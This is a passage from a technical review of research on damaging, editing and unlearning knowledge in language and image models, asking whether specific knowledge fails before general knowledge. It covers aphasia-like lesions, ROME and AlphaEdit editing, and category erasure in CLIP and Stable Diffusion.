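The results on depth partly contradict those from LLaVA. Roll and colleagues found that unclear meaning, wrong words and invented words came mainly from lesions in the first half of a model, while hesitations and sound-like errors peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through. Lesions in the last 30% had almost no effect, whereas in LLaVA they caused most of the invented words.

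Differences in the damage may explain some of this. Yang and colleagues added noise to every matrix in a layer, typically changing the weights more than deletion would, while Roll and colleagues deleted weights from one matrix at a time. Roll and colleagues found that damaging a single layer of a model with seven billion weights caused no detectable symptoms. Yang and colleagues also tried setting weights to zero in LLaVA, and the damaged model matched fewer patients than it did with noise.

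The two teams' conclusions are compatible. Yang and colleagues showed that some lesions produce the same mix of naming errors that a given patient makes, and Roll and colleagues showed that damaged models as a group don't have the same symptoms as patients as a group. When Roll and colleagues selected for lesions that resembled a particular type of aphasia, they did find some with somewhat similar symptoms.

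### Searching for a lesion that produces a chosen symptom

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) selects lesions much more deliberately, looking for ones that make a model sound like a person with Broca's aphasia, who speaks in broken fragments, or Wernicke's aphasia, who speaks fluently but makes little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Because damaged models often produce garbage that no patient would, they gave the classifier a separate category for it.

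The search for a lesion has three steps:

1. Switch off each attention head separately and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier then assigns the model's story to the target type.
2. Switch off heads together in that order, adding one at a time, until the classifier gives the target a probability above 50%.
3. Switch heads back on wherever this leaves the probability above 50%.

The search succeeded in 54 of the 66 combinations of 11 models, two stories and three targets (the third was aphasia of any type). Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' stories. One Llama 2 model with 101 attention heads switched off told Cinderella in a few broken phrases.

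Finding such a lesion through a search shows only that one exists. If one lesion in 100 made a story look like Broca's aphasia just because broken text varies, a search through 500 independent lesions would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Showing that the chosen heads have something to do with grammar requires the same lesion to produce the same symptom on prompts not used in the search.

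When the researchers ran this test on new prompts, the lesions chosen to cause Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in 1 of 184 answers. The lesions did cause general damage. The typical model answered 4 of 15 short questions correctly, down from 8.5, and its longer answers showed more symptoms of aphasia.

For most heads in a lesion, switching just that head back on removed the symptom, but the model then usually produced garbage and only rarely produced normal speech.

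In a typical model, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. Overall, they shared three times as many heads as chance would predict. The researchers conclude that the circuits for the two kinds of breakdown are entangled. A simpler explanation is that both searches began with heads that matter for writing in general. When switching off a head made a story look more like Broca's aphasia, it nearly always made the story look more like Wernicke's too, with a typical rank correlation of 0.93. Since the symptoms didn't carry over to new prompts, the overlap is weak evidence about whether grammar and meaning depend on the same heads.

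Another method did work on new prompts. The researchers subtracted a model's average activations on healthy people's transcripts from those on patients' transcripts, then added the difference to an undamaged model's activations as it wrote. The classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers. But this method adds information about how patients speak and removes nothing from the model, so it can't show what a model loses first.

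The same problem would affect a search for specific-to-general loss. A researcher looking for a lesion that erases "robin" and spares "animal" would probably find one, and might also find one that does the reverse. Neither lesion would show which loss is more common. To learn that, researchers need to choose lesions without regard to their effects and count all the results, as Yang and colleagues did when they ranked the pictures.

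### Separating "animal" from "cat"

None of these studies distinguishes a model that calls a dog "animal" from one that calls it "cat". The semantic errors reported by Yang and colleagues presumably include both, along with associated words such as "bone". The Text Aphasia Battery doesn't record how broad a wrong word is, and the classifier for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia labels whole stories rather than individual words.

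The damaged LLaVA named celery correctly less than 1% of the time, and 46% of its responses to the picture were semantic errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model recognised celery as a vegetable but didn't know which one. However, their error categories don't distinguish between answering "vegetable" and naming a different vegetable. The model failed on celery even with the mildest damage, so it probably had trouble recognising the picture in the first place.

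Yang and colleagues kept the individual answers from their runs, about 37 million, including some 865,000 semantic errors and 353,000 mixed ones. Somebody could re-sort these errors using the scheme in *Vocabulary relearning in semantic dementia*, a treatment study that counts "car" for a tractor as a co-ordinate error and "animal" for a donkey as a superordinate one. The WordNet database could automate most of the sorting. Associated words would need their own category. According to *The Nature and Neural Correlates of Semantic Association versus Conceptual Similarity*, people with semantic aphasia produce them but people with semantic dementia rarely do, so their frequency would also help show which patients the model resembles more.

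If the model loses specific knowledge first, answers like "cat" should appear with mild damage and give way to "animal" as damage increases, roughly as happens in patients with semantic dementia. The comparison should group lesions by overall accuracy rather than by noise level, because the same noise does far more harm in an early layer than in a late one.

A damaged model might also answer "animal" to any picture because the word is common, so its rate for pictures of animals has to be compared with its rate for pictures of objects. If the model answers "animal" to 3% of animal pictures and 2.5% of tool pictures, only the difference of half a percentage point reflects any knowledge of the category. The rate for "cat" needs the same correction.

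Even a careful count could miss broad knowledge. The researchers asked for a name, which encourages the kind of over-precise answer that Yona and colleagues found. Some broad answers may also have been counted as no-responses, since that category includes descriptions such as "some kind of animal".

A more direct test would ask the same damaged models two-option questions, such as "Is this an animal or a tool?" and "Is this a dog or a cat?". The chance of guessing correctly would be the same for both questions. Researchers could recreate each lesion from the random seeds, which determine which weights change and by how much, and compare the answers with the names the model produced under the same damage.

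## Editing facts and category memberships

Knowledge editing is meant to change a single fact, so any other loss is a side effect, whereas pruning and lesions harm whatever knowledge depends on the weights they change. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it outputs Paris instead of Seattle as the location of the Space Needle. If specific knowledge is more fragile than general knowledge, the edit should disturb facts about other Seattle landmarks before it disturbs general knowledge about towers.

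### How to move the Space Needle to Paris

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts, they first added noise to the subject's name and then restored the original activations at one layer and token position at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations in layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of the effect came from the MLPs in the middle layers.

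ROME therefore treats the second weight matrix of one MLP, *W*, as a store of keys and values. The key, *k*, is the list of activations that enters the matrix when the model reaches "Needle". The value, *v* = *Wk*, is the output that later layers use to produce "Seattle". An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key, *k*ₑ, by averaging the activations at "Needle" over 50 short random texts placed before the name.
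2. Search for a value, *v*ₑ, that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Change the matrix so that it produces this value for this key:

new *W* = *W* + (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ)(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

*C* records how strongly each input to the matrix is activated in Wikipedia text, and how strongly pairs of inputs are activated together. The method is called rank-one because the part it adds is a single component, with one input pattern and one output pattern.

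The formula also shows what happens to other subjects. For any other key *k*, the output moves in the same direction as the Space Needle's, by this share of the distance:

share = (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

Suppose there are only three activations: one for landmarks in general, one for the Space Needle and one for the Smith Tower, which is also in Seattle. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1, 0) and the Smith Tower's is (1, 0, 1). Without *C*, the Smith Tower would receive half of the change made to the Space Needle. If the landmark activation has four times the average squared strength of the others in ordinary text, *C* reduces this share to 0.25 / 1.25, or a fifth. ROME therefore writes an edit mainly into the activations that are distinctive to the subject, but similar subjects still receive some of it.

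To measure this spill, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of about 22,000 false facts. For each edit, they took other subjects that shared the original answer and checked whether the model still gave that answer a higher probability than the new one. GPT-2 XL did so 78.1% of the time before editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit. After fine-tuning (ordinary further training) on the new fact, GPT-2 XL scored 40.4% and the larger GPT-J scored 10.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so the fine-tuned models had started to prefer the new answer for the other subjects too.

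The second step is designed to preserve the subject's category, so if an edited model still classifies the Space Needle as a tower, that isn't evidence that general knowledge is naturally more robust.

### Turning a Labrador into a cow

Some edits change which category an item belongs to. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested whether the edited model also gives the item the properties of its new category. For example, a model edited to classify a cobra as a dog should also answer that a cobra barks. They wrote 976 edits by hand, covering 164 items in 41 categories, and applied them one at a time to the version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. The model then answered multiple-choice questions about the item's category and properties.

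The researchers separated properties that should change from those that the old and new categories share. They also tried telling the model in the prompt, without editing the weights, to imagine that the item belonged to the new category. Nineteen people answered the property questions after the same instruction.

| | New category chosen | New properties chosen | Shared properties chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
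| Before editing | 3% | 14% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 98% | 23% | 73% |
| ROME | 78% | 43% | 76% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 100% | 47% | 91% |
| People | Not tested | 86% | 91% |

Fine-tuning changed the name of the category and almost nothing else, since guessing would score roughly 25% on the properties. ROME did better but still failed on more than half of the new properties. The gap between models and people is wider after correction for guessing, with ROME at 0.24, the instruction at 0.29 and people at 0.81.

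Even when the instruction stated the new category and no weights were changed, the model chose the right new property less than half the time. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from this model's limited ability to reason from a category to its properties. The model is now several generations old, and a stronger one might do much better with the same edits. ROME's usual penalty for changing the continuation of "Labrador is a" could also work against an edit meant to change it.

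Scores on the shared properties barely changed, but a model unaffected by the edit would also have scored 78% on them. Powell and colleagues also kept every edit within a broad group such as animals or vehicles, so no edit should have made a Labrador stop being an animal. The scores therefore can't show whether a model's knowledge that a Labrador is an animal is harder to change than its knowledge that a Labrador is a dog. Edits that reclassify Labradors as vehicles could test this.

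Familiar items were slightly harder to edit than unfamiliar ones. ROME produced 40% of the new properties for typical items like the Labrador and 45% for less common ones like the Pekingese.

### Redefining a category

An edit can also change the definition of a category, which may affect how the model classifies the category's members. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) replaced the definitions of 452 concepts with those of other concepts. They then asked the edited models whether each concept's members still belonged to it, such as whether Victoria University Press was still a "publisher". Their test set, ConceptEdit, has 8,767 of these members.

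| Model and method | New definition, token by token | Members that left the category |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuning | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, ROME | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MEMIT | 91% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 96% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 95% | 17% |

MEMIT extends ROME by spreading each edit over several layers. The figures above are for new definitions taken from a related concept. With definitions from unrelated concepts, the highest figure for any method was 36%. Even that may be too high, because a damaged model that had become more likely to answer "no" would also appear to have moved members out of the category.

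The scores for definitions are also generous, because they measure whether the model predicts each token correctly when given the correct preceding ones. When the model writes a definition by itself, one early mistake can lead to others. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the definitions that Llama 2 wrote with the old and new ones. Fine-tuning did best, with 366 of the 452 closer to the new definition, but it had almost no effect on the members.

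The researchers also compared concepts in the middle of the hierarchy with those at the bottom. Some editing methods succeeded slightly more often on concepts at the bottom. This is one of the few direct comparisons of levels in the editing literature, but it measures how easily concepts can be edited rather than how easily models lose knowledge.

One reason the change doesn't spread may be that models retrieve definitions and memberships differently. When Wang and colleagues traced the concept "publisher" through Llama 2, they found that attention in the first ten layers was important for linking members to the category. ROME and MEMIT change only MLPs, not attention.

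### Swapping categories in the activations

Researchers can also change a category while the model is running, without editing its weights. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) did this in two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. One place hierarchy runs from Cairo to Egypt, Northern Africa and Africa.

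For each level, they fitted a linear map from a member's activations to those of its category. Running the map backwards gave a concept vector for each category, which is the direction its members have in common. To move Paris from France to Germany, they changed the activations at "Paris" in every layer:

new *h* = *h* + β‖*h*‖(*v*Germany − *v*France)

where ‖*h*‖ is the overall size of the activations and β sets the strength of the push. The swap succeeded if "Germany" became more probable than "France" as the continuation of "Paris is part of".

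| Model | Places | People | Organisations | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63% | 69% | 75% | 65% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 64% | 52% | 53% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 46% | 52% | 35% | 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | 55% | 25% | 46% | 12% | 12% |

Category membership was easier to read from the activations than to change. In Qwen3 14B, the vectors identified the right category for 80% of organisms, but swapping them changed the model's answer for only 12%. Maps learned from one kind of hierarchy could often identify categories in another but were much worse at changing the model's answers about it. The model therefore does not always use the directions that identify a category.

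The swaps show that a category is more than a word attached to each item, at least in the models where they usually worked. But Sakata and colleagues checked only the category they had targeted. In one successful case, they moved the Indian city of Silvassa to Japan. If the model's other knowledge changed to match, it would now place Silvassa in Eastern instead of Southern Asia, but still in Asia. Asking about the country, region and continent would show how far up the hierarchy the change extends. Varying β would show whether changing the continent takes a stronger edit than changing the country. One would expect this if broad contrasts are stronger than narrow ones here, as they are in word embeddings.

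### Many edits to one model

A useful editing method has to work for thousands of changes. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time and kept testing the models on earlier edits, neighbouring facts and four language tasks, such as recognising paraphrases.

With ROME, new edits succeeded almost every time until a breaking point, which came after anywhere from 100 to 1,000 edits. Before then, the models slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at the language tasks. At the breaking point, one edit wiped out nearly all of the earlier edits and the ability to do the tasks. The models therefore lost specific facts and general abilities together in both stages.

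With MEMIT, one model, GPT-J, came closer to losing specific knowledge first. It gradually lost earlier edits over about 1,400 steps while its scores on the language tasks held up. GPT-2 XL, however, lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its breaking point. Losing an edit also differs from ordinary forgetting, because the edits are false. If a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris goes back to placing it in Seattle, it has recovered its original knowledge.

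#### One edit that ruins a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of the model. A single ROME edit raised perplexity above 1,000 in 77 cases for GPT-2 XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2. In the worst case for GPT-J, perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391 and accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to zero. On two multiple-choice tests, the edited model scored close to chance.

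The facts were ordinary, such as who created Minecraft. In the two GPT models, the subjects that led to collapse were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traces the problem to ROME's keys. ROME averages the key over texts that have something before the subject, but a word at the very start of a prompt produces a very different key. When the update formula mixes the two kinds of key, its denominator can come close to zero, which makes the change to the weights enormous. Gupta and colleagues found that the edits that caused collapse moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

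*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) reports that a corrected version of ROME made 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J without a collapse. The sudden collapses under ROME are therefore better evidence of a software error than of how models organise knowledge. MEMIT's collapse needs another explanation, because the edit that triggered it was harmless when Gupta and colleagues made it before any others.

#### A partly damaged model

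Models that still work reasonably well after editing are more informative than ruined ones. Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2 with MEMIT, which raised its perplexity from 37 to about 100. The last column gives the share of the original score that remained after editing, corrected for guessing.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 78% | 71% | 73% |
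| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68% | 49% | 72% |
| Most sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 57% | 47% | 70% |
| Questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 20% | 7% | 34% |
| Exam questions in four subjects (MMLU) | 37% | 28% | 28% |
| Factual questions from memory (Natural Questions) | 19% | 1% | 6% |

Factual recall nearly disappeared while common sense largely survived, much as one would expect if the model lost detailed facts first. But the model also lost two thirds of its score on SQuAD, which depends much less on memory because the model has to find the answer in a supplied passage or recognise that it isn't there. The edits must therefore have damaged other abilities as well as factual recall. Making the same 107 edits with ROME left every score in the table almost unchanged, so the pattern is specific to MEMIT rather than a general effect of editing.

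*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) found that ROME did more harm when it edited concepts instead of facts. After 100 concept edits, Llama 2 did very badly on the edits and on general tasks, but it still did fairly well after 100 factual edits. Concept edits change definitions, which are much longer than the one-word answers changed by factual edits, so this doesn't show that broad knowledge is more fragile.

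### Protecting everything else

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to stop edits from spilling onto other facts. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix, *K*, and looked for directions that none of these keys use. Before adding an edit, Δ, to the weights, they multiply it by a matrix *P* that keeps only those unused directions. This makes Δ*PK* zero, so

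(*W* + Δ*P*)*K* = *WK*

and the output for all the protected keys stays the same, however large the edit. In practice the keys use every direction at least slightly. The researchers counted a direction as unused if its strength fell below a threshold, so the protection is only approximate.

After 2,000 edits, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave the new answer a higher probability than the original for 98.9% of the edited facts. Its scores on six general tests, including MMLU, stayed at their original level even after 3,000 edits. But for facts about neighbouring subjects, the share where the original answer was more probable fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, or from 0.79 to 0.36 after correction for guessing. With ROME and MEMIT, that share fell to about 50%.

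Here, the model got worse at recalling specific facts but kept its general abilities. But the facts' similarity to the edited ones seems to explain the loss better than their specificity does. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues tested the model on unrelated factual questions, which are just as specific, and its score stayed at about 32% after 2,000 edits. The two experiments used different facts and scoring, so the comparison is rough.

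Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the AlphaEdit experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits but found a sharp decline by 5,000.

| Edits | Llama 3: edited facts | Llama 3: neighbours | GPT-J: edited facts | GPT-J: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 89% | 16% | 83% |
| 2,000 | 99% | 69% | 100% | 76% |
| 5,000 | 49% | 49% | 48% | 51% |
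| 10,000 | 69% | 53% | 98% | 62% |

At 5,000 edits, every score is at chance level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may by then have used up the directions that the protected facts leave free. GPT-J's scores recovered after another 5,000 edits, which is hard to explain if no free directions were left. The researchers leave open whether the recovery was real or an artefact of the evaluation.

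Scores on the general tests fell later and more gradually. Llama 3's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Both final scores are worse than guessing, probably because the model had stopped giving answers in the expected form, so they can't show how much it still knew.

The edited models also produced incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when their other scores still looked good. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the edits or the released code caused this. If the edits caused it, a test that compares the probabilities of two answers can give a good score to a model that no longer produces coherent text.

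AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5 with three billion weights, where the score for neighbouring facts fell only from 84% to 80%. It failed on Gemma 2, possibly because that model rescales the output of each MLP, which the method doesn't allow for. It also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to 50% on both edited and neighbouring facts, so the test may not have worked on that model.

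### Similarity or specificity

Editing provides little evidence that models lose specific knowledge before general knowledge. A single edit usually changes one answer but too few of the other answers that should change with it. Too many edits, or one badly calculated edit, can damage both facts and general abilities. Between these extremes, facts close to the edited ones are damaged first, which resembles how Rogers and colleagues' damaged network confused similar animals. The cause is different because an edit pulls similar subjects towards one particular wrong answer.

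An experiment could separate the two explanations by editing 1,000 facts about individual birds. After every 100 edits, the model would answer narrow and broad two-choice questions about birds and tools that the edits don't mention. If similarity explains the loss, the model should first get the narrow questions about birds wrong while still answering those about tools correctly. If narrow knowledge is inherently more fragile, the model should also start to confuse a chisel with a screwdriver while it still knows that both are tools.

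## Unlearning narrow and broad categories

Instead of editing a category, developers can try to remove it through unlearning. The target can be narrow, like Labradors, or broad, like dogs. Researchers can ask which kind is easier to remove on purpose, and which other categories the model loses by accident. The accidental loss is closer to what happens to patients. Most experiments that vary the breadth of the target use models that recognise or generate images.

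### Dog breeds in CLIP

Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, worked with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP can name the dog in a photograph by picking the best match from a list of labels, so one photograph can test recognition of both the breed and its broader group. The study covered 99 breeds in 14 groups, such as retrievers and setters.

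They first removed ten breeds that CLIP recognised especially well, including the Labrador. They retrained CLIP on photographs of these breeds to minimise

max(0, 2 + *s*(own breed) − *s*(best other breed)) + 20 × *D*(other breeds) + 10 × *D*(groups)

where *s* is the match between the photograph and a label. The first term pushes the match with the dog's own breed below the match with another breed. *D* measures how far CLIP's scores for the remaining breeds, or for the groups, have moved from their original values. In a second experiment they removed whole groups, which meant removing every breed in those groups as well.

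| Target | Removed dogs: group right | Removed dogs: breed right | Other dogs: group right | Other dogs: breed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten breeds, before | 86.2% | 93.4% | 50.9% | 65.6% |
| Ten breeds, after | 88.2% | 2.0% | 48.2% | 54.6% |
| Groups, before | 76.8% | 80.3% | 53.5% | 67.3% |
| Groups, after | 10.5% | 8.0% | 52.4% | 60.1% |

After the first experiment, CLIP could hardly name the ten breeds but still put them in the right group. This resembles specific-to-general loss because the last term of the formula had protected the groups. *Sculpting Memory* (2025) produces the same outcome more directly in an image generator, by mapping "tench" to "fish".

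Tan and Gong found the groups harder to remove cleanly than the breeds. Their overall score, which combines how much CLIP forgot with how much else it kept, was 95 out of 100 for the breeds and 91 for the groups. The groups scored lower because CLIP forgot them less completely, since removing them did slightly less harm to its knowledge of the other dogs.

CLIP was often worse at group names than at breeds to begin with, which might make the group names easier to remove. But a request to remove a group also covers all its breeds, and CLIP identified many of those well. After a method called negative preference optimisation, CLIP still got the group right for 8% of the removed dogs and the breed right for 25%. Several other methods left a similar gap, although Tan and Gong's own method removed both about equally well. The group name could therefore be the easier part of a group request to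 remove. Five of the nine methods also scored higher on the groups than on the ten breeds, so groups were not harder for every method.

The removal was also less thorough than the table suggests. When the researchers tested the first model on a different collection of pet photographs, it named 72% of the removed breeds correctly, compared with 99% before unlearning. The second collection has fewer breeds to choose from, which makes the test easier, but CLIP could clearly still recognise these dogs.

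### Damage to names at the same level

Gradient ascent, the simplest method that Tan and Gong tested, only trains CLIP to do worse on the chosen photographs. It has no terms to protect other knowledge, so it gives a better idea of what else CLIP loses by accident. The table shows how much of its accuracy CLIP kept on the other dogs, after correcting for guessing among 14 groups or 99 breeds.

| Target | Group names kept | Breed names kept |
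|---|---|---|
| Breeds CLIP was most confident about | 2% | 1% |
| Breeds CLIP was less confident about | 52% | 2% |
| Breeds CLIP was least confident about | 24% | 4% |
| Groups | 7% | 42% |

In the first row, the damage was so severe that nothing survived at either level. The next two rows fit the specific-to-general pattern, because CLIP could no longer name other breeds but could still often place them in a group. The pattern reversed in the last row, where the target was a set of groups. CLIP lost the names of other groups but kept many names of other breeds, even though the request also covered the breeds within the removed groups.

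The accidental damage therefore fell mainly on names at the same level of generality as the target. This is probably because the training disturbs how CLIP compares competing labels, such as the names of different breeds. If the experiment had removed only narrow categories, this pattern would not have shown up, and narrow knowledge could easily have seemed more fragile.

### A cockroach that is no longer an insect

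Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026), in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, tried to remove one narrow category while sparing its siblings, the other members of the same broad category. Their image classifiers give only broad labels, such as "insect". The method, ERASE, leaves the weights alone and changes the picture instead:

new picture = picture + size of picture × (*a* × *d*cockroach − *b* × *d*siblings)

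Here *d*cockroach is the average change to the pixels that makes the classifier worse at labelling cockroaches as insects, and *d*siblings is the same for other insects. Subtracting *d*siblings protects accuracy on those other insects. The researchers tune *a* and *b* on training pictures. ERASE changes a picture only if the classifier has already labelled it an insect.

They also tested methods that change the weights. They used Tiny ImageNet and sorted its 200 narrow categories into 40 broad ones. The share of pictures given the correct broad label was as follows:

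| Method | Removed category | Siblings | All other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| ERASE | 15% | 69% | 83% |
| Knowledge distillation | 14% | 71% | 71% |
| Gradient ascent and descent | 11% | 65% | 67% |
| DELETE | 0% | 9% | 34% |

With ERASE, siblings lost about 15 percentage points and everything else lost less than one, but this gap is largely due to the method's design, since ERASE leaves most pictures of other things untouched. The weight-changing methods are more informative. DELETE harmed siblings far more than other categories, while knowledge distillation harmed both equally. Siblings are often at greater risk than other categories, but the size of the difference depends on the method.

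These results can't show whether narrow knowledge fails before broad knowledge. The classifier had no label for cockroaches, so "forgetting" them means no longer classifying them as insects. Nobody measured whether it could still distinguish cockroaches from beetles. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls this kind of set-up a model mismatch, because the model's labels are broader than the concept to be forgotten.

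### Erasing "vehicle" but not "car"

Text-to-image diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a written prompt. Developers use unlearning to stop these models from generating pictures of particular things.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used six methods to erase 11 broad categories from Stable Diffusion. They then prompted the edited models for members of each category, such as "car" or "red car", and checked whether the pictures still showed something from the erased category.

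| Erased category | Before | After, range over six methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 96% | 92–95% |
| Animal | 93% | 90–95% |
| Food | 94% | 88–94% |
| Accessory | 92% | 75–82% |
| Kitchen | 95% | 59–66% |

For seven of the 11 categories, every method left the figure above 80%. In the paper's examples, the models no longer drew food when the prompt contained the word "food", but they still drew a large pizza when prompted for one. The methods had mostly blocked the category's name, and a model can draw a pizza without using whatever connects the word "food" to pictures.

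Removing a category thoroughly seems to require erasing its members one by one. Saha and colleagues found that, for couches and teddy bears, erasing 63 variants in sequence (such as "red couch" and "large couch") worked better than erasing them all at once or erasing only the general name.

Here too, erasing a category did more accidental damage to things that were more similar to it. For example, erasing "blue couch" also stopped the models from drawing a blue chair.

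### The entanglement trade-off

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that such damage is unavoidable when concepts overlap inside the model. Prompts about dogs produce activations that occupy a region of the model's activation space. A concept's entanglement coefficient, κ, is the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

κ = volume shared with other concepts / volume of the concept's region

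Nobody can calculate these volumes directly, so the researchers recorded the activations for 50 prompts per concept at one layer, halfway through the drawing process. They then counted the share of dog prompts whose activations lay close to those of a neighbouring concept, meaning no further apart than those of two typical dog prompts. The share was 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

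The predicted trade-off is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / *L*

where ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the erased concept, γ is the average change in activations for other concepts, and *L* limits how much a given change in activations can alter the picture. For equally thorough erasure, the minimum disturbance should be 0.89 / 0.27, or 3.3 times, as large for dog as for castle.

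The proof depends on the doubtful assumption that the share of the dog's region occupied by other concepts equals the share of other concepts' prompts that fall in the dog's region. Suppose there are 100 other concepts, and five of them, all kinds of dog, cover the dog's whole region. κ is then 1, but only about 5% of the other concepts' prompts need to fall there. The formula is more plausible when applied only to a concept's close neighbours, which most of the experiments measure.

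With STEREO, the most aggressive method, erasing dog moved the activations for neighbours 3.4 times as far as erasing castle did, very close to the predicted ratio. With four other methods, the ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6. The next table shows how often each method kept the erased concept from appearing when the prompt named it, and how well the model could still draw the neighbours compared with before the erasure.

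| Method | Dog erased | Dog's neighbours kept | Castle erased | Castle's neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEREO | 100% | 2% | 100% | 32% |
| AdvUnlearn | 96% | 63% | 100% | 83% |
| SalUn | 90% | 58% | 97% | 68% |
| ESD | 75% | 94% | 88% | 83% |
| SEOT | 68% | 84% | 98% | 98% |

Castles were easier than dogs to erase without harming neighbouring concepts. ESD kept more of the dog's neighbours than of the castle's, but it also erased fewer dogs. The choice of method mattered at least as much as entanglement, since the share of the dog's neighbours that survived ranged from 2% to 94% across methods.

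#### Neighbours that are members

The dog and the castle, at the two ends of the range, also have different kinds of neighbours. The dog's are puppy, Labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs, while the castle's are mostly siblings, such as palace, fortress and cathedral. A developer who wants a model to stop drawing dogs presumably wants it to stop drawing beagles too. Wang and colleagues count damage to the dog's neighbours as collateral, but Saha and colleagues would count it as successful erasure.

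Entanglement is high partly because some neighbours are members of the category, as a beagle is a dog. Membership can't be the whole explanation, because snake, which the researchers added later, had a coefficient of only 0.37 even though all its neighbours are snakes. They also added fish, tree, butterfly and car, and nearly all the neighbours of the five new concepts were members of their categories. Averaged over four unlearning methods, the share of neighbours that survived fell steadily as entanglement rose, but only from 65% for snake to 59% for car.

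These five concepts also show how erasing a broad category affects the narrow ones within it. ESD stopped 98% of requests for a snake from producing one, but the model kept 81% of its ability to draw particular kinds, such as cobras. STEREO left only 25% of that ability. Narrow categories can survive the removal of a broad one or disappear with it, depending on how aggressively the method erases.

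### From images to text

No published study seems to have removed both narrow and broad categories from a language model and tested the model at both levels. The image results may not carry over to language models. A picture of a beagle is also a picture of a dog, so an image model can't keep the narrow category and completely lose the broad one. A language model could still describe beagles correctly but answer that they aren't dogs. It could also infer a removed category from the remaining information about its members, which CLIP can't do when it matches a picture to a label.

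The amount of overlap varies even among image models, so a coefficient from one model is a poor guide to another. Castle's coefficient was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but 0.72 in SDXL, a later version. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it was 0.77 when Wang and colleagues measured it earlier in image generation.

Language models have shared structure that could cause similar damage. *ExpertLens* (2025) reports that related concepts, such as dog and cat, share units with each other and with "animal", a pattern that disappeared when the researchers shuffled the categories. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) found that eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology did the most damage to topics close to the target, but the study varied the distance between topics, not their breadth.

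*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) comes closest to comparing levels of specificity in text. Gradient ascent affected proper nouns, which usually name particular people or things, more than common nouns, which often describe them. This fits the idea that specific knowledge is easier to remove. But names are rarer than most common nouns, and a model uses common nouns in many other contexts, so the result may have little to do with breadth.

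In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), two small language models, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, learned an invented taxonomy and then continued training on ordinary text alone, with no unlearning method. They forgot the individual facts within a few hundred steps, and their ability to use the taxonomy to infer further properties faded just as quickly. General knowledge did not outlast specific knowledge here, but these inferences depend on knowing which category an item belongs to, so they could hardly survive the loss of that fact.

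## Removing a hazardous capability and keeping the science around it

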